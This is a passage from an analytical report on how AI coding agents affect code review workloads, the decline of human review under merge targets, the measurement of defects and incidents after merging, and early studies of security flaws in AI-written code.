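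But volume was not the only problem. Once a reviewer opened a pull request, the active part of the review took 58.5% longer than before, according to Woodruff. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%, while the average size of a pull request did not change significantly.

These averages imply that very little of the additional work was ready to merge. Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month and reviewers sent back 13. It now opens 123, and reviewers send back about 31. The firm opens 23% more pull requests, but the number that pass without a request for changes has risen only 6%, from 87 to 92. Most of those sent back probably merge eventually, but only after another round of work by the submitter and the reviewer.

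The constant size matters because pull requests grew in other data. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that in the data Jain cited from the vendor Faros AI, the average pull request grew by 154% on teams with high AI adoption. Reviewers on those teams may have taken longer simply because each change was much bigger, and smaller changes might have solved much of the problem.

The extra requests for changes could come from higher standards rather than worse drafts. The junior engineer also said that their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. That rule would lengthen waits and probably lead to more requests for changes, even if the drafts were no worse than before. Pipeline Mag treats higher standards as a strong counterargument, and they may well account for part of the increase. But they do little to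 support the case for less review, because this company adopted its stricter rule after faulty code had already got through. The example comes from one of 21 interviews, so it is unclear how many firms did the same.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence than the rise in requested changes. By March 2026, AI review tools were writing 23.3% of review comments at these firms. If the researchers' count includes those, automated comments could make up most of the 35% increase. But the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so even if they had requested changes on every one of those, they couldn't account for the full 12-point rise in requested changes.

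An accidental experiment in June 2026 seems to suggest that better drafts from better models do not lead developers to merge more work. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of the developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to the older Opus 4.8. Hua found that the rate at which they merged work barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). But most developers in Hua's data merge their own pull requests, so the result provides little evidence about firms where a colleague has to approve the work first.

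The company data fit a mixture of the two explanations. Reviewers have more to read, and more of it needs correcting. How much a firm could gain by relaxing review depends on the balance between the two, which can't be worked out from the published averages. A firm can estimate it better from its own records by comparing the share of agent-written and human-written pull requests that reviewers send back, before and after any change in its approval rules. If the share rises equally for both, standards have probably become stricter. If it rises only for agents' work, and no new rule applies specifically to that work, worse drafts are the more likely cause. Reading a sample of the requests would also show whether reviewers are catching real faults or arguing about style.

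In the November version, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, even though pull requests rose by more than a third. Defenders of lighter review might cite this result, but these firms had increased their checking. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review grew by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Stable bug reports are what one would expect if the additional review was working. As Woodruff points out, bug reports are also a poor guide to outages, on which the paper has no data.

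The researchers' projections are likely to increase the pressure on review. In their simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues to improve at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff expects executives to see the difference as output lost to human review. However, the larger figure assumes that firms learn to review much faster, and a dashboard that shows only the time from submission to approval can't distinguish faster review from approving changes without reading them.

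## What happens to human review when merges are the target

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. He and colleagues studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

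### How much of the doubling came from AI

The AI tools were not randomly assigned, but developers started using them at different times, some before the target and many after it. The researchers could therefore use a staggered form of difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a developer's output with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Suppose one developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while a colleague who hasn't started goes from 20 to 22. The first developer's output has grown 1.3-fold and the colleague's 1.1-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18, an 18% gain.

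This assumes that the first developer would also have grown by 10% without AI. In support, the researchers found that developers' output had not been pulling away from their colleagues' in the months before they started using AI. The target applied to everyone, so a general response to it mostly cancels out. If the whole company had begun splitting its work and raised the count by 10%, that 10% would not appear in the estimated effect of AI. But if a developer began using AI and splitting work in the same month, the estimate would include the increase from splitting.

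Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output grew by a factor of 2.15 among the 246 developers who were active in both periods, so staff turnover doesn't explain the rise. With strict controls for anything that affected everyone in a given month, the estimated gain within developers was a factor of about 1.46. This combines a jump of roughly 12% when a developer started using AI with a further gain that grew as they used it more. The further gain is less certain, because developers who ship more also accumulate more AI-written code. Other versions of the analysis estimate a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 times in the months after adoption.

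The rest of the doubling came from a rise in early 2026 among both AI users and non-users. Better models, AI review tools, or something unrelated to AI may have caused it. He and colleagues therefore put AI's total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. They consider the company close to a best case because it had no cap on tool budgets and many new repositories. The gain was only 12% and not statistically significant in repositories from before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones.

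### Whether developers gamed the target

The researchers looked for four ways developers could have reached the target without producing more. If people had only responded to pressure, the count should have jumped soon after the announcement. It rose only about 10% then, and each developer's gains began when that developer took up AI. If developers had split their work, pull requests should have shrunk, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They did not pad the count with routine work either. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.9 times as much maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, since developers were active on about 15 days a month instead of 14.

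The check on size is the weakest. The number of files in each pull request stayed about the same, so the growth in lines may only reflect wordier code. The growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because the researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker and couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that came with the AI-written code. Still, the four checks together make it unlikely that developers reached the target mainly by gaming it.

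All four concern the people who write changes. A company can also raise its merge count by making changes easier to merge, and this company's review process changed a great deal.

### How the company kept up

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review, which covered about 19% of pull requests before and about 84% after.

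Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% before the target to about 21% at the end, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

These percentages give a misleading idea of what reviewers did because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in the later period. The table applies the percentages to these totals to give approximate counts.

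| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 145 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. A company that tracked only how much its staff reviewed would see an increase and miss the growth in unreviewed changes.

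It could also conclude that the queue had cleared. He and colleagues found that, at the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least about 66 hours from start to finish. That threshold then came down. For pull requests with a substantive review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. The overall threshold came down because a smaller share of changes received a substantive review.

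Among changes by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, so the decline was not specific to agents' work. The labeled changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. By the end, though, around 90% of pull requests carried the label, so a general decline in review was mostly a decline in the review of AI-written code.

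None of this produced a visible rise in faults. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just fixing more bugs. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers may have used AI for safer changes and the study's measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

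Comment counts are also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because someone can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. Comments can also have little to do with checking the code. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a substantial share of human comments on agents' pull requests tell the agent what to do next. The fall in substantive review is therefore a sign that scrutiny has declined, but it doesn't measure the size of the decline.

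### How common this is

Most companies say that people still check AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 82% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey in the United States and Europe said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), based on an earlier survey of 500 engineering leaders with LeadDev, found that 57% still had a person review every line.

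The 82% offers limited reassurance, because an engineer at the company with the merge target, where people still reviewed 68% of pull requests, could truthfully have given the same answer. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Respondents also reported relying on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, with 47% saying their organisations do this. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and benefits if companies believe their reviewers are overloaded.

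Public code gives a more direct view, but the results depend on whom researchers count as a reviewer. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), part of an index of agents' activity on GitHub, covers 230 agent pull requests that merged in May and early June 2026. All came from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. The public record shows no human reviewer other than the author for 44.3% of them. That is much higher than the roughly 14% that Agarwal and colleagues found by early 2026.

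Part of the gap may come from whether the developer who set the task counts as the reviewer or the author. If the agent works through that developer's account, Amplifying counts the change as unreviewed, however carefully the developer read it. Amplifying also sampled 120 pull requests for each agent regardless of how much the agent produced, so its overall rate isn't the share of all agents' work that goes unreviewed. Review rates ranged from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code.

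Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) reports that 54.5% of a later sample of 268 pull requests, from July and August, had no human reviewer. This isn't good evidence of a decline in review, because the later table adds an agent, ZCode, whose review rate was only 13.3%. Among the other agents, Cursor's review rate fell to 70.7% while Claude Code's rose to 44.4%.

People can keep reviewing the same share of merged changes but review them less thoroughly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Among merged changes with no detected AI use, people reviewed about 80% both in early 2024 and two years later. But by mid-2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% of that level for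 changes with detectable AI use.

Some of the fall in comments per line may come from the measure itself. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than before, and if agents use more lines for the same job, comments per line will fall even when reviewers are just as careful. The result is clearer for 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk with automated tools. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024, and that share has since dropped to under 30% at its lowest.

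Silent approval was common before coding agents arrived. At the company with the target, half of all pull requests were already approved silently in early 2025. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) found that 62% of approvals in 261 repositories contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same repositories in 2022. Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a tool that quizzes people on the changes they approve. But if its figures are about right, more than half of approvals in those repositories were already silent in 2022.

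### Whether AI review relieves the reviewers

The company with the target relied on AI reviewers to handle the extra work. Other companies might expect the same tools to shorten the queue without making human reviews less thorough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this through interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large multinational software company.

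When the researchers asked developers there about AI review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who had never used it, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.16).

Newman and colleagues suspect that overload drives people to AI review. One developer they interviewed built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. If they are right, the tools may be helping people who would otherwise be further behind, so the survey doesn't show that AI review is useless. But it gives a company no reason to assume that adding AI reviewers will free enough time for people to keep reviewing as before. Only 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those who struggle with review may have been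 more likely to answer.

Of the respondents, 47% also said that since AI-assisted coding arrived, they had more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they had done so less often. Pressure to review faster had become more frequent for 42% and less frequent for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues who submit changes that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said performance reviews may give more weight to numbers such as the need "to merge 3 PRs a week". Under such a target, a slow reviewer can directly affect a colleague's standing.

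People might comment less for a more benign reason. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and intent. If AI catches the small mistakes first, a careful reviewer has less to write. This probably explains some of the silent approvals at companies with automated review, but not why so many people think their own reviews fall short.

### Deciding to review less and drifting into it

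Some companies reduce review on purpose. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who releases risky work without requesting a review must have a person review later changes until their record improves. Gill gave no figures on how well this works, but the policy applies to a defined kind of change and provides a way to restore review.

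In other cases, review declines while the official rules stay the same. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the vendor Faros AI in which pull requests merged without review rose 31.3%. In Osmani's account, reviewers couldn't keep pace, unread code began to merge, and this became normal: "There was no decision to stop reviewing". The percentage alone is weak support for that account, because if it refers to the number of unreviewed merges, and total merges grew by more than 31.3%, the unreviewed share fell.

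The records of individual reviewers are better evidence of drift. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people asked for changes in 11.2% of their earliest reviews of agents' work and 5.6% of their latest. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points also wrote about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented as much as before. Better code from the agents could explain part of this, but reviews can become less strict without anyone changing a rule.

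Both seem to have happened at the company with the merge target. It chose to introduce AI reviewers and, late in the study period, began auto-approving some pull requests. The median reviewer also kept commenting on about three reviews a month while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals. He et al. describe no policy that called for this change in reviewing, and a growing queue is enough to explain it.

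A company can more easily tell whether less review did any harm if the reduction came from a new approval rule than if it came from drift. A rule has a starting date and applies to particular changes, so the company can compare defects before and after it, or between changes that it covers and changes that it doesn't. Because drift has no starting date, the period chosen as "before" may already include months of weaker review.

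The merge count doesn't show whether a person reviewed a change or how carefully. Suppose four similar fixes merge on the same day. One colleague reads the first closely and asks for another test. Another approves the second without opening it. An auto-approval rule approves the third, and an administrator merges the fourth without review while everyone is busy. Throughput rises by four, just as it would if people had read all of them.

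Weaker review can also raise the number of merges. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said they could produce five pull requests a day, but that responding to review comments and waiting for new builds held them back. At the company with the target, auto-approval began late in the study, so it may have contributed to the unexplained rise in early 2026. A company that relaxes review and then cites a rise in merges as a reason to relax it further is relying partly on an effect of the first change.

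Companies usually have the data to notice a decline in substantive reviews, because platforms such as GitHub record who approved a change and whether they wrote anything. In the LeadDev survey, however, 24% said their organisations track no review metrics. A monthly chart of substantive reviews, marked with the dates of any rule changes, would help show whether a new rule or gradual drift caused the decline. A sudden drop when a rule takes effect suggests the rule, while a slow decline that began months earlier suggests drift.

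## Measuring defects that get past review

Since a merge count can't show whether review has weakened, companies usually look for harm that appears after the merge. Every measure of escaped defects has a delay, because a defect is counted only after a person or a monitoring program notices it and someone records a response.

Suppose an agent corrects an online shop's delivery dates in June, and the correction works except in the week after the clocks change. The tests pass and a colleague approves the change without comment. The fault first shows in late October, when customers start receiving the wrong dates. Support staff log the complaints as a bug, and an engineer patches the code instead of reverting the June change, because other code now depends on it. The shop's revert count stays at zero, and a search for fixes within 90 days of the merge doesn't find the patch.

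### What each measure catches

Teams differ a great deal in how quickly they notice faults, so the delays here are only typical.

| Measure | What it catches | Usual delay | Who must notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Changes that someone undid completely | Hours to weeks | A developer who finds undoing easier than repairing |
| Follow-up fixes | Changes that needed a later correction | Days to months | Whoever works on the code next, or someone who alerts them |
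| Change fail rate | Deployments that needed immediate repair | Minutes to days | Monitoring software or the engineer on call |
| Incidents | Disruptions serious enough for a formal response | Minutes to months | Monitoring software, the engineer on call or customers |
| Reported bugs | Faults that someone wrote up | Days to years | A tester, a colleague or a customer |

Reverts are the easiest sign of a defect to count, since they often have a standard commit message. But a team that can ask an agent for a quick patch has less reason to revert, so its revert rate may fall even if it merges just as many defects.

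Counting follow-up fixes captures those patches, but the fixes are harder to identify. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched popular open-source projects for fixes that merged within 30 days of an agent's change and touched at least one of the same files. It found a candidate for 1,032 of 4,505 agent merges. People and a language model then checked whether each candidate corrected the earlier change, and verified a fix for only 203 merges. A dashboard that counts every candidate could therefore overstate the number of merges that were later fixed about fivefold.

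Harvey defines the change fail rate as a share of deployments rather than of merges, so it can rise when each deployment contains more merges, even if the individual changes are no worse. Suppose 2% of merges contain a fault that needs immediate repair, and each deployment contains five merges. The chance that a deployment fails is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If the team doubles its merges but deploys no more often, each deployment contains ten merges, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

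Counts of incidents and bugs come closest to what users experience, but they also depend on how well a company detects and reports problems. A company that installs better monitoring will record more incidents, and one whose support staff are too busy to file reports will record fewer bugs. An incident can also be unrelated to a recent merge, for example if a supplier's service goes down.

### How growth changes the figures

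Suppose a constant 2% of a company's merges are faulty. At 1,000 merges a month, the company accepts 20 faulty changes. If merges triple to 3,000, it accepts 60. A report that gives only the rate will correctly describe quality as stable, but the engineers on call will have three times as many faults to deal with. To keep the number of faulty changes at 20, the company would have to cut its fault rate to about 0.7%.

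After its monthly merges more than doubled, Spotify reviewed whether its quality and reliability controls could handle the increase, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company changed its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to roll back faulty releases.

Growth in merges can also make the rate look better than it is. Suppose merges rise from 1,000 in May to 1,500 in June, 2% of each month's merges are faulty, and developers revert every faulty change the month after it merged. In June they revert 20 of May's changes. The dashboard divides those 20 reverts by June's 1,500 merges and shows 1.3%. If merges stay at 1,500 in July, developers revert 30 of June's changes and the figure returns to 2%. The same delay can hide a real decline in quality. If 3% of June's merges were faulty, the dashboard would still show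 1.3% in June, and the 45 reverts would appear only in July.

A company can avoid this by assigning each revert to the month in which the faulty change merged and giving every month the same time to accumulate reverts. With a 90-day allowance, the latest three months have no final figure, so anyone who wants to relax review based on last month's results would have to wait until they are complete.

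The distortion is much smaller when growth is gradual. If merges grow by 8% a month, roughly the pace at the company with the merge target, a one-month delay makes a true rate of 2% look like 1.85%. The delay therefore probably explains only part of the fall in that company's revert share. He and colleagues estimated that AI use there raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, so the number of reverts grew even as their share fell.

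### Different results from the same public code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents' and people's merges from the first half of 2025. They found that 3.7% of the agents' merges and 2.3% of the people's needed a verified fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of these fixes came in the first week.

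The comparison included merges only through late May 2025, so that each had a full 30 days of follow-up. This left only four merges from Cursor and no verified fixes for GitHub Copilot, so the results mostly reflect early versions of OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's agent, Devin. Later agents may do better or worse.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same public dataset but looked for reverts within 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from people's.

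Codex and Devin rank in opposite orders in these two studies. Codex needed verified fixes for 5.5% of its merges and Devin for 3.7%, but Codex had fewer than half as many reverts per merge. Developers who use Codex may prefer patching to reverting. The projects also differed, because Kraishan took the human sample only from 810 projects where agents were active too, while most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. Some of those other projects may rarely revert anything.

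The method for finding reverts may have added to the difference. Kraishan looked for revert-like messages among later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so the search could pick up a revert of somebody else's change to that file. This might explain why people's revert rate was about five times their rate of verified fixes, even though repairs are presumably more common than complete reversals. The longer window explains some of the gap, but probably not all. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared changes within projects and checked what each fix corrected.

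Researchers can also start from known bug fixes and trace each bug back to the commit that introduced it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses this method and reports that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain such a commit, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The method misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

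None of these comparisons measures how many faults review prevents, and simple comparisons among agents' changes can mislead. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues pooled all projects, agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly shorter reviews and fewer review items, such as comments. Within a project, however, a change with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult changes, which are also more likely to go wrong. A company that compares its heavily and lightly reviewed changes could easily conclude that review causes faults.

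### What company records show

Counting defects gives a misspelt label the same weight as a system failure. *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures severity as well as defect density, the number of defects relative to the amount of code. It applies a difference-in-differences analysis to records from a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. Defect density did not fall significantly after adoption, but the defects were more severe.

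The result also depended on how developers used the assistant. Chat use was associated with more defects and more severe ones, while code completion was associated with fewer but more severe defects. The chat result is more worrying for companies that use agents, because directing an agent is more like chatting than like accepting a suggested line. But developers may turn to chat when a problem is hard, which could explain some of the defects. The tool was also an assistant that left the developer to put the change together, so the result may not carry over to agents.

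The largest reported increases in incidents come from Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers on about 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives results from the latest twelve months of the company's data.

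| Reported change | March 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average pull request size | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Merges without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |

The March figures for incidents can't all describe the same teams. If incidents per pull request rose 3.43-fold while monthly incidents rose only 1.58-fold, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Faros reports that merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The likely explanation is that different companies supplied the data for different measures, and that averages of percentage changes can be extreme. A team that goes from one incident to six counts as a 500% increase in the average, however small the team is.

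The newer figures are more consistent with each other. Incidents rose 2.25-fold in total and 1.15-fold per pull request, which implies that pull requests roughly doubled. Most of the rise therefore came from the larger number of changes, much as it did at the invented company whose fault rate stayed at 2% while its merges tripled. People who still quote a tripling of incidents per pull request are using a figure that Faros has since replaced.

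Larger pull requests may account for the remaining rise. If size grew 1.72-fold and incidents per pull request rose 1.15-fold, incidents per changed line fell by about a third. By the same calculation, bugs per changed line fell by about 16%. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a static-analysis program to inspect 1,210 bug fixes by agents, and found that the size of the changes accounted for most of the large differences between agents in how many issues they appeared to introduce. But dividing by lines can make agents look better than they are, because extra lines lower the rate even when they do nothing useful.

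Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low, so a change in monitoring or a busy year could have contributed to the increases. The March version included only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so readers wouldn't have seen a quality measure that stayed flat. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the March data came from agents that had worked without a person starting the task, so the results mostly concern developers who used AI themselves.

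ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* cites a smaller increase reported by Cortex, another vendor of software for engineering teams. Pull requests per author rose 20%, and incidents per pull request rose about 23%. If both figures describe the same teams, incidents per author rose nearly 50%.

The AI review vendor CodeRabbit counted faults at an earlier stage. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compares 320 open-source pull requests written with AI to 150 written without it. According to ITPro, those written with AI averaged 10.83 issues and the others 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. David Loker of CodeRabbit acknowledged that the company had trouble confirming whether a person or AI had written the code.

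These findings came from a review, so they don't show how many faults would have reached users. Some may have been minor or mistaken, and a pull request with more lines gives a reviewer more to find. If the ratio is right, though, it supports keeping a check before the merge, because AI-written changes have more to correct at that point. CodeRabbit's own product could do that check, so the company benefits from this conclusion.

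### What DORA found about stability

DORA relies on surveys rather than engineering records. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA began tracking unplanned repairs because the change fail rate had not correlated with its other measures. RedMonk expects unplanned repairs to be more common than failures, so the newer measure can reveal problems that the older one misses.

According to HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost*, DORA's 2024 survey linked AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. DORA repeated the survey in 2025 with nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). This time, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported less stable delivery. Harvey told TechTarget that DORA had expressed the 2025 effects in standard deviations, so subtracting one year's figure from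 the other's can't show whether stability has improved.

Worse changes and larger deployments would both raise the change fail rate, and a survey can't separate the two. Respondents also estimate these rates themselves. Still, the link between AI use and instability appeared in two surveys a year apart, even though the link with throughput reversed between them. A general shift in how people felt about AI doesn't easily explain that pattern.

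DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a company from a decline in quality when it uses AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises a May 2026 DORA report, which concludes that AI worsens existing problems in organisations that lack mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews. In its March data, Faros found the same decline in quality at companies with strong and weak practices. It attributes the disagreement to DORA's use of surveys, because developers may feel productive before the faults appear. That explanation is plausible, but Faros's argument that companies should improve how AI writes code also fits what it sells. Google Cloud, which owns DORA, has a commercial interest too, because it sells AI tools and cloud platforms.

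In *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) presents code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to move beyond, and suggests they can reduce instability in the process. Harvey does not treat instability as a reason to keep review in its current form. DORA's findings on instability support keeping some effective check, which could be a human reviewer, better testing or smaller deployments.

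### Why reverts can stay flat while incidents rise

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of reverts at the company with the merge target, and Sarkar found no significant change at companies that adopted Cursor's agent. These results are consistent with the vendors' reports of more incidents, because more merges produce more faults even if the same share is faulty, and developers can repair many faults without a revert. The severity of faults can also change while their frequency stays the same, as it did at the car manufacturer.

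Sarkar followed reverts for six months, which is long enough to catch a crash that appears on the first day but could miss a fault in code that runs only at the end of a financial year. Incident counts can include these slow faults because a company records an incident when it happens, however old the code is. But that delay makes it harder to tell which policy let the fault through. If the shop had stopped reviewing agents' changes in June and resumed in September, the delivery-date fault would appear in October's figures, when review was back in place.

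The risk also varies with the code the AI has to change. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to tidy 5,000 short programs from coding competitions without changing what the programs did, then ran each program's tests. They rated the programs from 1 to 10 using CodeHealth, a score from CodeScene, which sells code-analysis software and employs both Borg and Tornhill. The score falls when code has features such as deeply nested logic, and 9 or more counts as healthy.

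Five mid-sized models broke healthy programs 15% to 30% less often than unhealthy ones. The most reliable model broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the unhealthy ones. In a smaller test with 1,000 programs, neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Claude Code showed a statistically significant difference between healthy and unhealthy programs. Claude Code broke about 4% of the healthy programs and 5% of the unhealthy ones, even though it could not run code to check its work.

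TechIntelPro's *AI Coding Assistants Raise Defect Risk 30%+ in Unhealthy Code* (2026), a CodeScene press release, presents this as an increase in defect risk of at least 30%, but for two of the five mid-sized models the increase was 17% and 25%. The researchers counted failed tests, which a team would normally see before merging, and they didn't compare AI with human programmers. Their result gives a company a reason to check its older code separately, but it doesn't show how many more defects will reach users. Messy code may be less of a problem for current agents, which are more capable than the models in the study.

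A company-wide average can hide this kind of difference. At the company with the merge target, most of the measurable gain from AI came in newer repositories, so the flat share of reverted changes is weak evidence of how well agents' changes would work in the older ones.

The results also depend on which changes go to an agent or merge without review. Developers may assign agents the safer tasks, and companies usually exempt their least risky changes from review first. Those changes can have a low revert rate under any policy. The rate may rise when the company extends the exemption to harder work, even if the agent has not become worse.

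Companies also respond differently to additional code. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied put much more labour into review, and their bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Faros's customers merged more changes without any review, and their bugs per pull request rose. This difference would be expected if review catches faults, but it is only weak evidence that lighter review caused the rise. The two groups may record bugs differently, and larger pull requests could explain the rise at Faros's customers.

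## Counting security flaws in AI-written code

Reverts, bug reports and incident counts all depend on somebody noticing a problem. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years because the software works for everyone who uses it as intended. Suppose an agent adds a page to the online shop where customers can look up an order by its number. The page shows the right order, the tests pass, and customers like it. But the page doesn't check whether the order belongs to the person looking it up, so anybody who types in a different number can read a stranger's name and address. Customers have nothing to complain about and the team has no reason to revert the change, so the team may not discover the flaw until someone has stolen data.

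A company that wants to know whether lighter review has made its code less secure therefore has to search for flaws, and the answer depends heavily on how it searches.

### What to count

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make software do something its owners don't want, such as reveal private data. Researchers usually classify vulnerabilities with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weakness types. An easy way to search for them is with a scanner, a program that inspects code for patterns associated with known weaknesses. Each match is called a finding, and a finding is a false positive if the code is safe. Scanners also miss real vulnerabilities. For example, a scanner may find no suspicious line in the shop's order page, because the flaw there is a missing check.

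False positives can greatly inflate a count of security flaws. As part of a study of reverts, Kraishan searched the lines that pull requests added for text patterns associated with eight types of security weakness. An early version of one pattern also matched ordinary lines that import other files, which inflated the count for that type about 150-fold until Kraishan narrowed the pattern. Even after that correction, the matches are only suspicious code, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

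Researchers can get firmer evidence by running the program and attacking it. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but if one attack fails, another might still work.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the method of detection. Here are figures for an invented team:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 200 |
| Lines changed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
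| Vulnerabilities | 5 | 16 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100 changes | 5 | 8 |

The team could truthfully report 20% fewer vulnerabilities per line of code. But each change is 60% more likely to introduce a vulnerability, and attackers have more than three times as many to exploit. The rate per change is more useful than the rate per line for decisions about review, because people approve whole changes, while the total number of vulnerabilities measures the company's exposure.

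### Experiments before coding agents

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) reports the best-known early experiment, which tested GitHub Copilot when it was an autocomplete tool. Copilot completed programs in situations where a security mistake was likely, and roughly 40% of its completions were vulnerable. The researchers did not give people the same tasks, so the figure doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than a programmer.

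Two user studies from 2022 compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who didn't. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues, however, found little added risk.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Perry's team mostly chose short tasks that depended on security, such as encrypting a message, so one bad suggestion could make the answer insecure. Sandoval's team had students write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which people easily make dangerous memory errors even without AI. In both studies a person decided which suggestions to keep, so neither shows what happens when an agent writes the whole change.

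### Code that works and code that is secure

Newer benchmarks score the same code separately on whether it works and whether it is secure. *BaxBench* (2025) has AI models write the server side of 28 web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. It tests whether each program works and then attacks it.

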